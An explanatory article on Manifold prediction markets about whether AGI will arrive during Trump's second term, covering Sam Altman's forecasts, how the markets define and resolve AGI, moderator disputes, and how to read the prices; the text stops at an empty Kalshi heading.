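# Manifold markets on whether AGI will arrive during Trump's second term

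## What Altman said and how Manifold turns it into a bet

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a human can. In January 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, predicted that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term as US president. That term ends at noon on 20 January 2029. Manifold is a prediction market site where users write questions about the future and bet play money on the answers. The price of a bet serves as a running estimate of the probability. To bet on Altman's prediction, people need a test for AGI, somebody to rule on the outcome, and a deadline, which Altman supplied.

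### The remark

In a long interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Altman said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" (quoted in Hetzner, 2025, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power*). He added that getting that right seemed really important, and argued that AI was at a juncture that must "transcend any political issues". Altman was giving $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund, a plan that Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) had reported in December. "I support any president," he told Bloomberg, though Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, a write-up of the interview for Sherwood News, pointed out that he had given nothing to Joe Biden's inauguration.

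Altman offered the date as a supporting point in an answer about dealing with the new administration. He gave no number and no reasoning for it, and an executive who wants Washington's attention has an obvious motive to say that AGI will arrive during this president's term. Still, he probably didn't make the view up for the occasion. In a blog post from the same month, which TIME quotes, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

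Others had made bolder forecasts than Altman. According to TIME, Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had both said AI could outsmart humans by 2026. Researchers were much more cautious. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them, the collective estimate was a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans on most tasks by 2027.

### What he meant by AGI

In the same interview Altman complained that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that for each level you can find people who would call it AGI, and he hoped the levels would give a better sense of progress than asking whether something is or isn't AGI. The levels may be useful for running a lab, but they are awkward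 for a bet, which usually has to end in yes or no. Although Altman forecast in the interview that AGI would come within four years, the headline on PYMNTS's report of it announced that OpenAI's new model had already passed the AGI threshold.

Keegan quotes Altman wondering whether a program could decide to become a doctor, whether it should match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it would have to be. Altman had no precise answers. The closest he came to a test was his view that a lot of people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if you could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer.

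This is a far lower bar than OpenAI's official definition of AGI, which has historically been "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A remote software engineer does one job, entirely through a computer. An AI could be superb at that job and still not meet the official definition because it couldn't do most of what nurses, lawyers or site managers are paid to do.

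OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, contained a third definition. TIME reports that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the companies reportedly defined as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for the earliest investors. OpenAI didn't expect to make any profit until 2029, so actual profits were unlikely to settle the question before Trump left office. But OpenAI's board could have declared AGI earlier, because the contract required only that a system be capable of earning that much and left the decision to the board's reasonable discretion.

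### What a bet has to pin down

Even with a definition of AGI, Altman's "probably" is imprecise. It presumably means more than 50%, which could be 55% or 95%. A single outcome can't refute it, because even a 60% forecast allows a 40% chance that AGI won't arrive in time. But traders can disagree with him in advance. If a market with a fair test stands at 35%, its traders think he was overconfident, and they could be right about that even if AGI then arrives.

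The word "developed" is harder to interpret. A lab usually has a working model for some time before releasing it, so a strict reading of Altman's word would count a system that OpenAI finished in December 2028 and announced the next summer. But a bet can't be settled on evidence that only the lab can see, so in practice a market has to require something public, such as a release, a test result or a credible announcement. That makes the bet somewhat harder to win than the original claim is to meet. Altman also didn't say that OpenAI would be the developer, so AGI from Google or a Chinese lab would count.

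"During this president's term" is mostly easy to interpret, but Trump could leave office early. Someone would then have to decide whether Altman meant the four-year term or Trump's time in office. A market with a fixed calendar date avoids this problem.

### What Altman has said since

On 20 January 2025, the day the term began, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations, amid rumors that OpenAI had already made the breakthrough in secret. Fortune (2025) also reports that he told the German newspaper Die Welt that September he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that do things humans cannot. This probably isn't a retreat, even though 2030 falls after Trump's term, because doing what no human can do is a higher bar than working as a remote engineer, and "very surprised" expresses more confidence than "probably".

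In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might fail to meet them. The second date is ten months before the end of Trump's term, and an AI that does the whole job of a researcher would more than meet the "AGI-ish" standard, so the timetable fits the original prediction.

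His 2026 statements go further, and they are not entirely consistent. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He conceded that literally building AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs. In July, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. The same month he announced that the singularity had arrived, a word that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explains as the point where AI surpasses humans. It is hard to see how AI could have passed that point if AGI was still only close.

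In August, Altman came closer to giving a date. He expected OpenAI to have an internal system that one could call AGI by the end of 2026, according to the headline of Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), and he already put the company's Astra model at the level of a research intern. An internal system would satisfy "developed", but there might be no evidence for resolving a market.

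OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI might as well use to its advantage. The point is fair, and it matters for the bets. Declaring AGI would have had legal and financial consequences while the Microsoft clause stood, but it now has few such consequences for OpenAI, so a declaration is weak evidence that anything in particular has happened.

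Days before the launch, Altman may have gone further and told a podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term". *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports the quote, but it is a blog post from an account named hermes-bot and deserves little trust on its own. Altman made a similar point at a Semafor event in November, where he said that AGI has no clear line and that one can't say it was absent before and is suddenly here. A clip of this answer went viral as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, a misreading that *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (金融界, 2026) corrects. In the same answer, Altman said that OpenAI uses its own AI to speed up work on the next model, but that AI "absolutely" does not yet design its successors without human supervision.

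Altman has kept to his predicted date for AGI and, if anything, moved it earlier. But if AGI has no clear threshold, it can't arrive on a particular day, and whether his prediction comes true depends on who sets a threshold and where. Altman has in effect left that decision to others, and on Manifold the person who wrote the question makes it.

### How a bet on Manifold works

Anyone with an account can create a market, which is a question with written rules for settling it. New users get 1,000 units of mana (Ṁ), the site's play money, which they cannot turn into cash. In a yes/no market, they spend it on shares. Each YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, and NO shares do the reverse. At a price of 75%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.75, so someone who thinks the true chance is 85% would expect to profit from buying it. Buying YES pushes the price up and buying NO pushes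 it down, which is why Manifold's FAQ treats the price as the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

A trader doesn't have to find an opponent. Manifold first matches each bet against limit orders, which are standing offers that other users have left at a price of their choosing. Whatever remains goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and will always trade. Its rule, which Manifold gives in its technical documentation, is

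y^p · n^(1−p) = k

where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, and k is a quantity that every trade must leave unchanged. The constant p is the opening probability, which the creator chooses, as Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains. The current price follows from the rule: it is p·n divided by (p·n + (1−p)·y). For a market that opened at 50% this comes down to n / (y + n), and the product y × n has to stay constant.

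Suppose such a market on AGI has 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares in its pool, no limit orders and no fees. The product of the two share counts is 1,000,000, and the price is 50%. A trader who believes Altman and reads "probably" as 60% bets Ṁ100 on YES.

1. The market maker turns the Ṁ100 into 100 YES and 100 NO shares. This is a fair exchange, because one share of every such pair will pay Ṁ1. The pool now holds 1,100 of each.
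2. It hands YES shares to the trader until the product is back at 1,000,000. With 1,100 NO shares in the pool, that leaves about 909 YES, so the trader receives about 191.
3. The new price is 1,100 / 2,009, or about 54.8%.

The trader has paid a little over Ṁ0.52 per share. If the market resolves yes, the 191 shares pay Ṁ191, a profit of Ṁ91. If it resolves no, the trader loses the Ṁ100. The bet makes an average profit of about Ṁ15 if the chance of yes is 60%, and an average loss of between Ṁ4 and Ṁ5 if it is 50%. Later bets don't change the payout, although the trader can sell early at the current price. Moving this market to 60% would have taken about Ṁ225. In a pool ten times as large, the same Ṁ100 would have moved the price only to about 50.5%, so the price in a small pool can reflect one person's optimism.

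A bet on AGI by 2029 can tie up mana for years. Manifold partly offsets this with loans against open positions, including a free daily loan worth 1–3% of what the user holds.

The creator resolves the market by choosing the final answer, which pays the winners. Manifold lets creators use their own judgment, and they may settle on a percentage if the truth seems to lie between yes and no. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances, and only they or the staff can cancel a market and return the stakes. Manifold's founders have openly acknowledged that a creator can be dishonest or make a ruling you disagree with. Creators also become inactive. Under Manifold's guidance for moderators, a creator is active if they have bet, commented or made a market in the past two weeks. The guidance also covers stepping in for absent creators when the answer is obvious, but with AGI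 it may well not be.

Tighter rules help, up to a point. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that the more precisely you specify the criteria, the more likely they are to stop matching the question people wanted answered. Someone who buys YES on AGI is therefore betting partly on the technology and partly on how one person will interpret the rules.

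Metaculus, the other large site with forecasts on AGI, has no trading. *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* notes that Metaculus users state their probabilities directly, while Manifold users bet that the current probability is too high or too low. Metaculus combines the individual forecasts into one and scores each forecaster on accuracy. Its moderators review questions before they open.

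## How the markets define AGI and who decides

No well-traded Manifold market seems to ask directly whether AGI will arrive during Trump's term. A natural place to ask was *What Will Happen During Trump's Second Term (2025-2029)?*, where users can add their own answers and bet on each. On 14 November 2024, seven weeks before Bloomberg published Altman's remark, it had 594 traders and answers on topics from cannabis law to Trump's nicknames, but AGI was not among the leading ones. Its rules would have left the meaning of AGI to the "consensus of credible reporting". The creator may also cancel answers unrelated to Trump, which might have included AGI.

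The closest markets in form are two by a user called RemNi, on whether AGI will arrive before Vladimir Putin stops leading Russia and before Xi Jinping stops leading China. RemNi also wrote the best substitute, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, which had 249 traders on 18 April 2026. Its deadline falls almost three weeks before Trump's term ends, so if AGI arrived in the second week of January 2029, Altman would be right but people who bet YES would lose.

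### The before-2029 market

RemNi defined AGI as AI that understands and learns about as broadly as people do, handles many kinds of problems, and can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It can also reason, plan, think abstractly, "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The market resolves yes if such a system is "created and publicly announced" before 1 January 2029. The same text applies to 25 markets, with deadlines from the start of 2024 to the start of 2048.

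This definition leaves most of the hard choices open. One trader noticed that "any intellectual task that a human being can" might mean what an average person can do or what the best specialist in each field can do. The rules set no test and no limit on cost. They require an announcement but don't specify who has to make it or who has to believe it.

In an early comment under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi wrote that they hadn't yet found a clear set of criteria they liked. They promised to stay as close as possible to the general consensus on what AGI means, and to write a list of criteria themselves if they couldn't find a good one. They never posted a list, and had deleted their account by mid-March 2025.

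### The argument over a new rule

Manifold moderator dreev, who also trades, reported this in the comments under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. Somebody now had to decide what phrases like "learn quickly" meant. dreev proposed that RemNi's markets should mirror Manifold's *AGI When?*, a much larger market with about 1,100 traders, which supplies the date for the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. Traders in that market bet on when an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with humans and machines and try to tell them apart.

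Most of the traders who replied disliked the idea. One had bet in RemNi's markets because they didn't rest on a Turing test. Another argued that such a test would go wrong in both directions, and that judges who knew the weaknesses of current models would fill it with trick questions, which a real AGI and many of the human participants might fail. A third pointed out that the big labs try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a market based on a test of deception would probably resolve yes a year or two late.

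The most persistent objection concerned learning. RemNi's definition requires a system that learns from experience, which a conversation of a few hours hardly tests. The trader MalachiteEagle considered this kind of learning the key step still missing between the models of early 2025 and AGI. Another trader, Primer, observed that "learns from experience" could mean a model that constantly retrains itself, or that extensive note-taking might be enough, like that of the Claude model then playing Pokémon.

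Primer suggested cancelling all of RemNi's markets and starting again with better rules. Another user objected that cancellation would take back profits people had already made and make the whole site worse. Primer also wanted moderators without a stake to take part, because traders were already betting on which substitute rule would win.

dreev did have a stake, and said so. In notes that stood under the same market on 1 November 2025, which drew on private discussions with other moderators, Manifold's dreev disclosed "betting heavily on NO" in RemNi's markets. dreev expected the main alternative to the Turing test, a definition based on remote work, to be even harder to satisfy. The proposal to use the Turing test therefore ran against dreev's own bets. The notes also recorded "universal agreement" that passing a long, expert Turing test was at least necessary for a yes. This was wrong,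 since several traders had told dreev in the spring that the test was useless.

By then dreev had created a separate AGI market and offered it as an honest attempt at the best definition for betting. The trader Dulaman called this an attempt to "co-opt" RemNi's question for a much weaker definition, arguing that an AI could replace a programmer on a code repository without being able to learn from experience. DavidHiggs replied that an AI able to do most remote jobs would very likely need that ability. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on how many jobs the definition requires the AI to do.

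### The rule since November 2025

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added a ruling to the descriptions of RemNi's markets, including the before-2029 market and *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. The ruling makes dreev's market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the baseline. If dreev's market resolves no for every year through 2028, the before-2029 market also resolves no. If it resolves yes for one of those years, Stralor wrote, "we dig into the nitty gritty".

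A yes from dreev is therefore necessary but not sufficient. RemNi's text still applies, so the moderators would also have to check whether the system learns from experience and whether anyone announced it in time. Stralor's edit links to a comment under the before-2026 market for guidance on what a yes might look like. In the discussion there, dreev had accepted that RemNi wanted a somewhat stricter standard than other AGI markets. One trader had already guessed that moderators would be "predictably more conservative" than the creator, and the edit supports that guess because it adds a requirement for a yes without adding another way to reach one.

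The baseline market was a surprising choice for RemNi's 23 open markets to depend on. On 30 October, three days before the edit, it had 40 traders, and its description included a warning in capital letters not to trade yet because the definition was still a work in progress. In the market's FAQ, dreev predicted that it would probably resolve the same way as other AGI markets on Manifold.

Its central idea is the "drop-in remote worker", which dreev took from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. An AI counts as AGI if it can join video calls, send emails, write code and use any website, all at least as well as humans. This resembles Altman's remote employee, except that being a great software engineer would not be enough.

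Cost matters as well as ability. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human doesn't count. One that is slower but much cheaper, or more expensive but much faster, can count if it commonly makes sense to use it instead of hiring someone. dreev later said that an employer could do better than the AI only by spending a fortune on a rare superstar or saving money by hiring somebody barely literate, and that the AI should be the better deal almost everywhere between those extremes. Employers who prefer a human for legal, ethical or public relations reasons don't affect the result, and neither does work that somebody has to do in person.

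The AI doesn't have to be publicly available, but dreev won't take the word of "Sam Altman or whoever" and intends to "err on the side of disbelieving". The Turing test now matters much less than it did. In an earlier version of the rules on Manifold, passing a long, adversarial test was a "necessary but not sufficient condition". Primer then asked how an honest AI could pass, since it would admit to being an AI. dreev first suggested that the human participants could pretend to be AIs too, and later dropped the requirement.

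Some important choices remained open in the October copy. dreev liked a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI as competent, expert or virtuoso, but hadn't picked a grade, and a virtuoso AI could take much longer to arrive than a competent one. dreev had also wondered what share of remote workers the AI must be able to replace, and suggested a college-educated native speaker of median ability as the benchmark. The description ends with automatic summaries of dreev's comments, placed under a warning from dreev not to believe them, so it is hard to tell which of these ideas are rules.

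dreev bets in the baseline market too, and promises to explain the reasoning behind any ruling, listen to objections and hand the final decision to someone else if needed. At least one trader withdrew over the prospect of judgment calls. dreev's defense is that rules for a question like this are so hard to write that trust in the creator matters more than whether the creator has a bet. There is something to this, and dreev has been unusually open about the conflict. Still, somebody who bet heavily on NO in RemNi's markets now makes the first ruling on them, and if that ruling is no, the moderators never reach the second stage.

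### Other definitions on Manifold

*AGI When?* resolves to the year when an AI exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". "Adversarial" means that the judges try their hardest to unmask the AI and the human participants try their hardest to prove they are human. The description's models for the test are a Metaculus question and a bet on the site Long Bets between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. dreev understands the Metaculus version to involve interviews of at least two hours, with AI experts as judges and PhD-level scientists as the humans.

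The length of the interviews matters. Traders circulated a study in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes. A bigger problem is that perhaps nobody will hold a proper test. When a trader asked when tests would take place, the others could point only to one that Long Bets seemed committed to organizing in 2029. The wording requires an AI capable of passing, so Manifold could resolve the market without a test, but then somebody would have to judge how an interview would have gone. The criteria are also "still in draft form".

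Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score instead of an interview. The score comes from a definition by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 58.

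To score above 95, a system must lose fewer than five points, less than half of what one area is worth. An AI that got perfect marks in the other nine areas but couldn't store new long-term memories would score 90 and fail. The threshold therefore requires something close to RemNi's "learn from experience", which the Turing test doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly leave economic value aside, so the score doesn't measure whether anyone would hire the AI.

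For a yes, the developer must also release the system to outside customers. The score must come from Hendrycks and colleagues, or from a third party that credibly follows their method, within six months of the release. "By 2029" means before 2029, so that answer has the same deadline as RemNi's market. These rules are the most precise of any market described here, but the market had only 11 traders on 14 December 2025.

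The third approach is to ask what a company says about its own system. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* covered the period up to the end of 2025 and had about 1,800 traders by July of that year. The market used OpenAI's official definition of AGI. A "hint" meant an official action that OpenAI would otherwise take only after achieving AGI, such as withholding a system from Microsoft under the AGI clause in their contract. The creator explained in a comment that OpenAI might make its claim privately, in which case traders would have to infer it from the use of the clause. The creator planned to judge hints subjectively and, unlike dreev, promised not to trade.

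That creator deleted their account too. By 17 January 2025, traders were arguing over what counted. One thought OpenAI might have hinted at AGI when it announced that its o3 model had beaten humans on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Another replied that o3 had reached human level in too few domains. A third feared that executives might invoke the clause just to escape the contract, which would resolve the market to yes without any AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had also changed their agreement since the creator wrote the rules. One trader complained that people were now "betting on how some mod will interpret" what the creator or the traders had meant.

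The market most likely resolved no. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved no, and OpenAI is a major lab. But that question was about claims, and a Manifold moderator could in principle have accepted a hint.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a lab declares in 2027 that it has built AGI, and many experts disagree. In the before-2029 market, this would satisfy little more than the requirement that AGI be "publicly announced". dreev would start by disbelieving the claim and ask whether employers now preferred the AI to remote workers. Even if they did, the moderators would have to apply RemNi's definition, and RemNi had promised to follow a consensus that wouldn't exist. The market would probably resolve to no. The declaration has no bearing on the Turing test or the Hendrycks score, which require somebody to examine the system itself.

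The company-claim rule, if it still ran, would produce a yes as long as the lab was OpenAI and used its official definition. Even Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" might have passed as a hint. Some smaller markets settle this case in advance:

- Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’* requires both an announcement by a major lab and a general consensus among independent experts, so it would resolve no.
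- Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* accepts the first credible announcement from either country "regardless of whether the claim is later disputed", so it would resolve yes.
- Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had* AGI leaves the matter to a poll that its creator repeats every January.

A model might prove famous theorems and score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the reasoning test, but fail at some ordinary office work. It would not count as AGI on a literal reading of RemNi's "any intellectual task". dreev's standard is slightly looser, since the AI only has to win almost everywhere. If the model failed only at some rare specialty, dreev might rule yes and leave the moderators to decide how literally to read RemNi's "any". If it failed at something most office jobs include, such as keeping track of a project for several weeks,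 employers would still need people and dreev would presumably rule no. The theorems would count for little, because dreev created the market after watching AI solve hard mathematics problems that had once seemed to require AGI.

The same model might pass the Turing test, because two hours of conversation can't show whether it would lose track of a project in the third week. Expert judges could still expose it if they knew what to ask. On the Hendrycks scale, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning together are worth at most 20 points, and proving a theorem that no human can prove earns no extra credit. The rest of the score depends on why the model fails at office work. Poor long-term memory would ruin its score, while a lack of trade knowledge might not affect it. OpenAI could call the model AGI without contradicting its own definition, which covers only "most" valuable work.

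The third case is a system that a lab finishes in 2028 and announces in February 2029, after the term has ended. Altman would be right, because he said "developed". The before-2029 market would resolve no, because RemNi required both creation and announcement before the deadline. But dreev's market doesn't require the system to be public, so dreev could use evidence from 2029 to rule that AGI had arrived in 2028. If the baseline resolved yes in this way, the moderators should still follow RemNi's text and resolve the before-2029 market no.

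*AGI When?* would resolve to 2028 if Manifold were convinced that the system existed by then and could have passed. Under the Hendrycks rule, the answer for 2029 would be no, because the system must be released by the deadline even if its score comes later. A company-claim market with the same deadline would also resolve no, unless OpenAI had privately invoked an AGI clause in 2028. That exception probably no longer applies, since Brockman says the term "AGI" no longer triggers anything in a contract.

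If Trump left office early and AGI then arrived before January 2029, these four rules would apply unchanged, because they all use calendar dates. The before-2029 market would resolve yes if the system met the standard and somebody had announced it. A market modeled on RemNi's questions about Putin and Xi would resolve no, because Trump would have stopped being president first. A market on "Trump's second term" would need a ruling. One Manifold market asks whether that term will end on schedule, and its creator treats resignation, removal and death as changes to the end date. On that reading, AGI under a successor would fall outside the term. But one could equally argue that a presidential term lasts four years and that the vice president serves out the rest of it.

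## What the prices have been and how to read them

No AGI price is tied to Trump's term. The closest in form are from RemNi's markets on Putin and Xi. On 7 June 2025, traders gave AGI a 52% chance of arriving before Putin stops leading Russia and a 40% chance before Xi stops leading China, according to the list in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*. But neither leader has a fixed date for leaving office, so these prices also depend on how long traders expect each to stay in power.

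The price of the remaining market, on AGI before 2029, more than halved in 2025 and had recovered only slightly by April 2026. The table also shows RemNi's markets with deadlines one year earlier and one year later. The later one is Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*.

| Date | AGI before 2028 | AGI before 2029 | AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 47% | 57% | – |
| 3 April 2025 | 25% | 50% | 58% |
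| 9 April 2025 | 34% | 52% | 61% |
| 10 April 2025 | 34% | 52% | 65% |
| 7 June 2025 | 33% | 48% | 56% |
| 30 October 2025 | – | 26% | – |
| 4 November 2025 | 14% | – | – |
| 23 November 2025 | – | 25% | – |
| 18 April 2026 | – | 29% | – |
| 9 May 2026 | 15% | – | – |

Subtracting one column from the next gives the chance that traders assigned to a single year. They gave 2028 about a 15% chance in June 2025 and about 14% in spring 2026, so almost all of the fall in the before-2029 market came from traders lowering the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028.

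### Why the price fell in 2025

The price fell from 57% to 48% between February and June, and to 26% by 30 October. Stralor's ruling, which made the market depend on dreev's, came three days later, so it can't have caused the fall. The price barely moved after the ruling. On 23 November it was 25%, with the same 222 traders as before and only about Ṁ1,000 of new trading.

The passage of time explains little of the change in price. In April 2025 traders gave AGI only a 5% chance of arriving before 2026, so learning that it hadn't would have lowered the before-2029 price from 52% to about 49%.

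Someone commenting on Manifold's before-2027 market asked why the price had dropped. The trader Dulaman replied that hype had been very high after OpenAI announced its o3 model, then died down as people used newer models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Dulaman said few people had tried these at their most powerful settings, so progress seemed "much less dramatic than what tech leaders have been saying". Dulaman then noticed that the price had started falling before o3 came out on 16 April 2025, which didn't fit this explanation. Another trader suggested that people had realized RemNi was gone and that moderators would be stricter.

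Both explanations are probably right, but for different months. RemNi's account had disappeared by mid-March, and the before-2028 price fell from 47% to 25% between early February and 3 April. A stricter judge would lower the prices for the nearest deadlines most, which would explain why the before-2029 price fell only seven points over the same weeks. But by June traders had had three months to notice that RemNi was gone, so disappointment with the models fits the later fall better. In a discussion under the before-2028 market, DavidHiggs wrote that people who follow AI closely had perhaps, for a few months, thought AGI more likely than not by the end of the decade, "but certainly not anymore". The Forbes writer Rob Toews, quoted on Manifold, likewise described expectations at the start of 2025 as "sky-high".

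These are a few people's guesses about why others bet as they did. One or two large traders, perhaps including dreev, may also have caused much of the price movement.

The heads of the big labs did not share the disappointment. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes Dario Amodei as saying in January 2025 that he expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years. A year later he said AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continued.

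### From New Year's Day to the end of the term

The market's deadline falls 20 days before Trump's term ends, but the gap barely changes the probability. On 10 April 2025, Manifold prices implied a 52% chance of AGI before 2029 and 65% before 2030, a difference of 13 points for 2029 itself. If AGI was equally likely to arrive on any day of that year, the first 20 days account for 13 × 20/365, or about 0.7 points. With the June prices, the correction is 0.4 points. A correction of this size would raise the April 2026 figure from 29% to roughly 30%.

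Altman's word "developed" makes a bigger difference. If a lab kept AGI secret for six months, it could finish the system on the last day of Trump's term and announce it as late as 20 July 2029. At the April 2025 prices, the first 200 days of 2029 account for about 7 percentage points, ten times as much as the calendar correction. A trader who expected that kind of secrecy should have given Altman's claim a probability of about 59%.

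The adjustment is bigger if the prediction is read as "while Trump is president", because he may not complete the term. On 18 December 2025 Manifold put the chance that he does at 77%, up from 73% in July. That market tracks the predictions of the forecaster Nate Silver, who had said 75%. Another Manifold market, *Will Trump’s second presidential term NOT end exactly on January 20, 2029*, implied 75% in May 2026, but it had only nine traders and would also count an extended term as an abnormal end.

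Multiplying 30% by 0.77 gives 23%. This assumes that AGI and an early departure by Trump are independent, and that AGI arrives at the very end of the term. The second assumption understates the chance that Altman is right, because if AGI came in 2027 and Trump left in 2028, it would still have come during Trump's presidency.

A fairer calculation uses the spring 2026 prices year by year. Traders gave AGI 3 points before 2027, 12 points for 2027 and 14 for 2028. Spread the 23% risk of an early departure evenly from December 2025 to the end of the term, and the chance that Trump is still president is about 95% in autumn 2026, 89% in mid-2027 and 81% in mid-2028. The sum is then

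3 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.89 + 14 × 0.81 ≈ 25

and January 2029 adds about half a point. So requiring Trump to be in office takes the price from about 30% to about 25%.

If Trump leaving office early and AGI arriving are linked, the probability that AGI arrives while he is president could be anywhere from 7% to 30%. It would be 7% if, whenever Trump left early, AGI arrived after he left but before the term was due to end. It would be 30% if he never left before AGI arrived. Most of the reasons a president leaves early, such as illness, have little to do with AI, so 25% seems reasonable.

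### Why a long-dated price may mislead

Manifold has a good record overall. According to Manifold, its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, and in the 2022 US midterm elections it beat every other prediction market platform and roughly matched the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight. Real money doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) describes a comparison by the writer Jeremiah Johnson in which the two real-money markets came fourth and sixth. Johnson explains that many people bet on the candidate they want to win, while fees, long waits and legal limits keep better-informed traders from correcting them.

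Traders betting on AGI may have to wait years for their mana, whereas an election ends with an official count soon after most of the betting. On 18 April 2026, with the price on Manifold at 29%, a NO share cost about Ṁ0.71. Someone who thought the true chance of AGI was 25% would value that share at Ṁ0.75. That is an expected gain of about 2% a year until the deadline, and a trader can easily do better in markets that close within a month.

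If every trader put the probability at 25% and wanted a return of at least 5% a year, none would bet at prices between about 22% and 34%. The range extends further upward because NO shares cost more than YES shares at these prices, so each point of profit ties up more mana. Long waits therefore tend to inflate the prices of unlikely events. The trader SahilDeshmukh thought the before-2027 price was much too high, and wrote that putting everything on NO was the only reasonable bet for anyone with more mana and the patience to wait.

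Manifold's loans reduce the problem, and traders can sell early if the price moves in their favor. A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed going further by letting users exchange present play money for future play money at a market rate.

Thin trading is another weakness. The before-2029 market had 249 traders in April 2026, and they had traded only about Ṁ12,000 over the previous five and a half months. RemNi's before-2026 market was busier, but in March 2025 a single bet of Ṁ4,000, four times a new user's starting balance, took its price from 10% to 5%. Another, of Ṁ1,250, took it from 9% to 5%. Somebody must have pushed the price back up between the two bets, as traders are supposed to do when they think one person has moved it too far, but a month later it was at 5% again. Simple inconsistencies can also go uncorrected. On 10 April 2025, AGI before 2038 was at 79% and AGI before 2039 was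 at 78%, although AGI before 2039 must be at least as likely.

Larger markets offer a check on the 29% estimate for AGI before 2029. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page listing dreev's markets, showed one with 985 traders and a 54% probability that AI would pass the Long Bets Turing test by the end of 2029. That market allows an extra year and its test is probably easier, so the two estimates are compatible.

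Prices on smaller markets vary widely, and you can find support for almost any view of AGI on Manifold if you choose the market. One Manifold market with ten traders had AGI by 2030 at 50% in May 2026, while The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036.

Doubt about how dreev and the moderators would rule probably pushes the price down. If traders think there is a 20% chance that the judges would refuse to resolve the market yes even after the arrival of something most people would call AGI, a price of 29% corresponds to a belief of about 36% that AGI will arrive. The possibility of cancellation matters less because it returns everyone's stake, unless traders expect it mainly in disputed cases where AGI has arguably arrived. The judges' standards are part of the question for a trader, but that is not much help to someone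 who only wants to know about AI.

YES bettors may also have no use for their winnings. SahilDeshmukh argued that if AGI exists "we're all done for anyways, so no point having mana". A YES share pays out only if AGI arrives, so a trader who agrees should pay less for it than their estimated probability of AGI. If traders valued mana half as much after AGI as they otherwise would, a 29% price would correspond to a believed probability of about 45%.

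This effect is probably much smaller in practice. Another trader replied that SahilDeshmukh would be "alive and ok for quite some time" after AGI. Mana can't buy much with or without AGI, and people who bet it for fun or reputation might enjoy having been right about AGI more than about anything else. A YES bettor can also sell before AGI arrives, once others come to expect it.

Nobody seems to have measured these distortions for this market. Traders could think the chance of AGI is well above or below 29%, but it takes strong assumptions to get from that price to Altman's "probably". If traders expected their winnings to be worth half as much after AGI, and saw a 20% chance that the judges would refuse to recognize it, the price would imply that they put the chance of AGI at about 56%. Neither assumption would be enough alone.

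### The Kalshi contract

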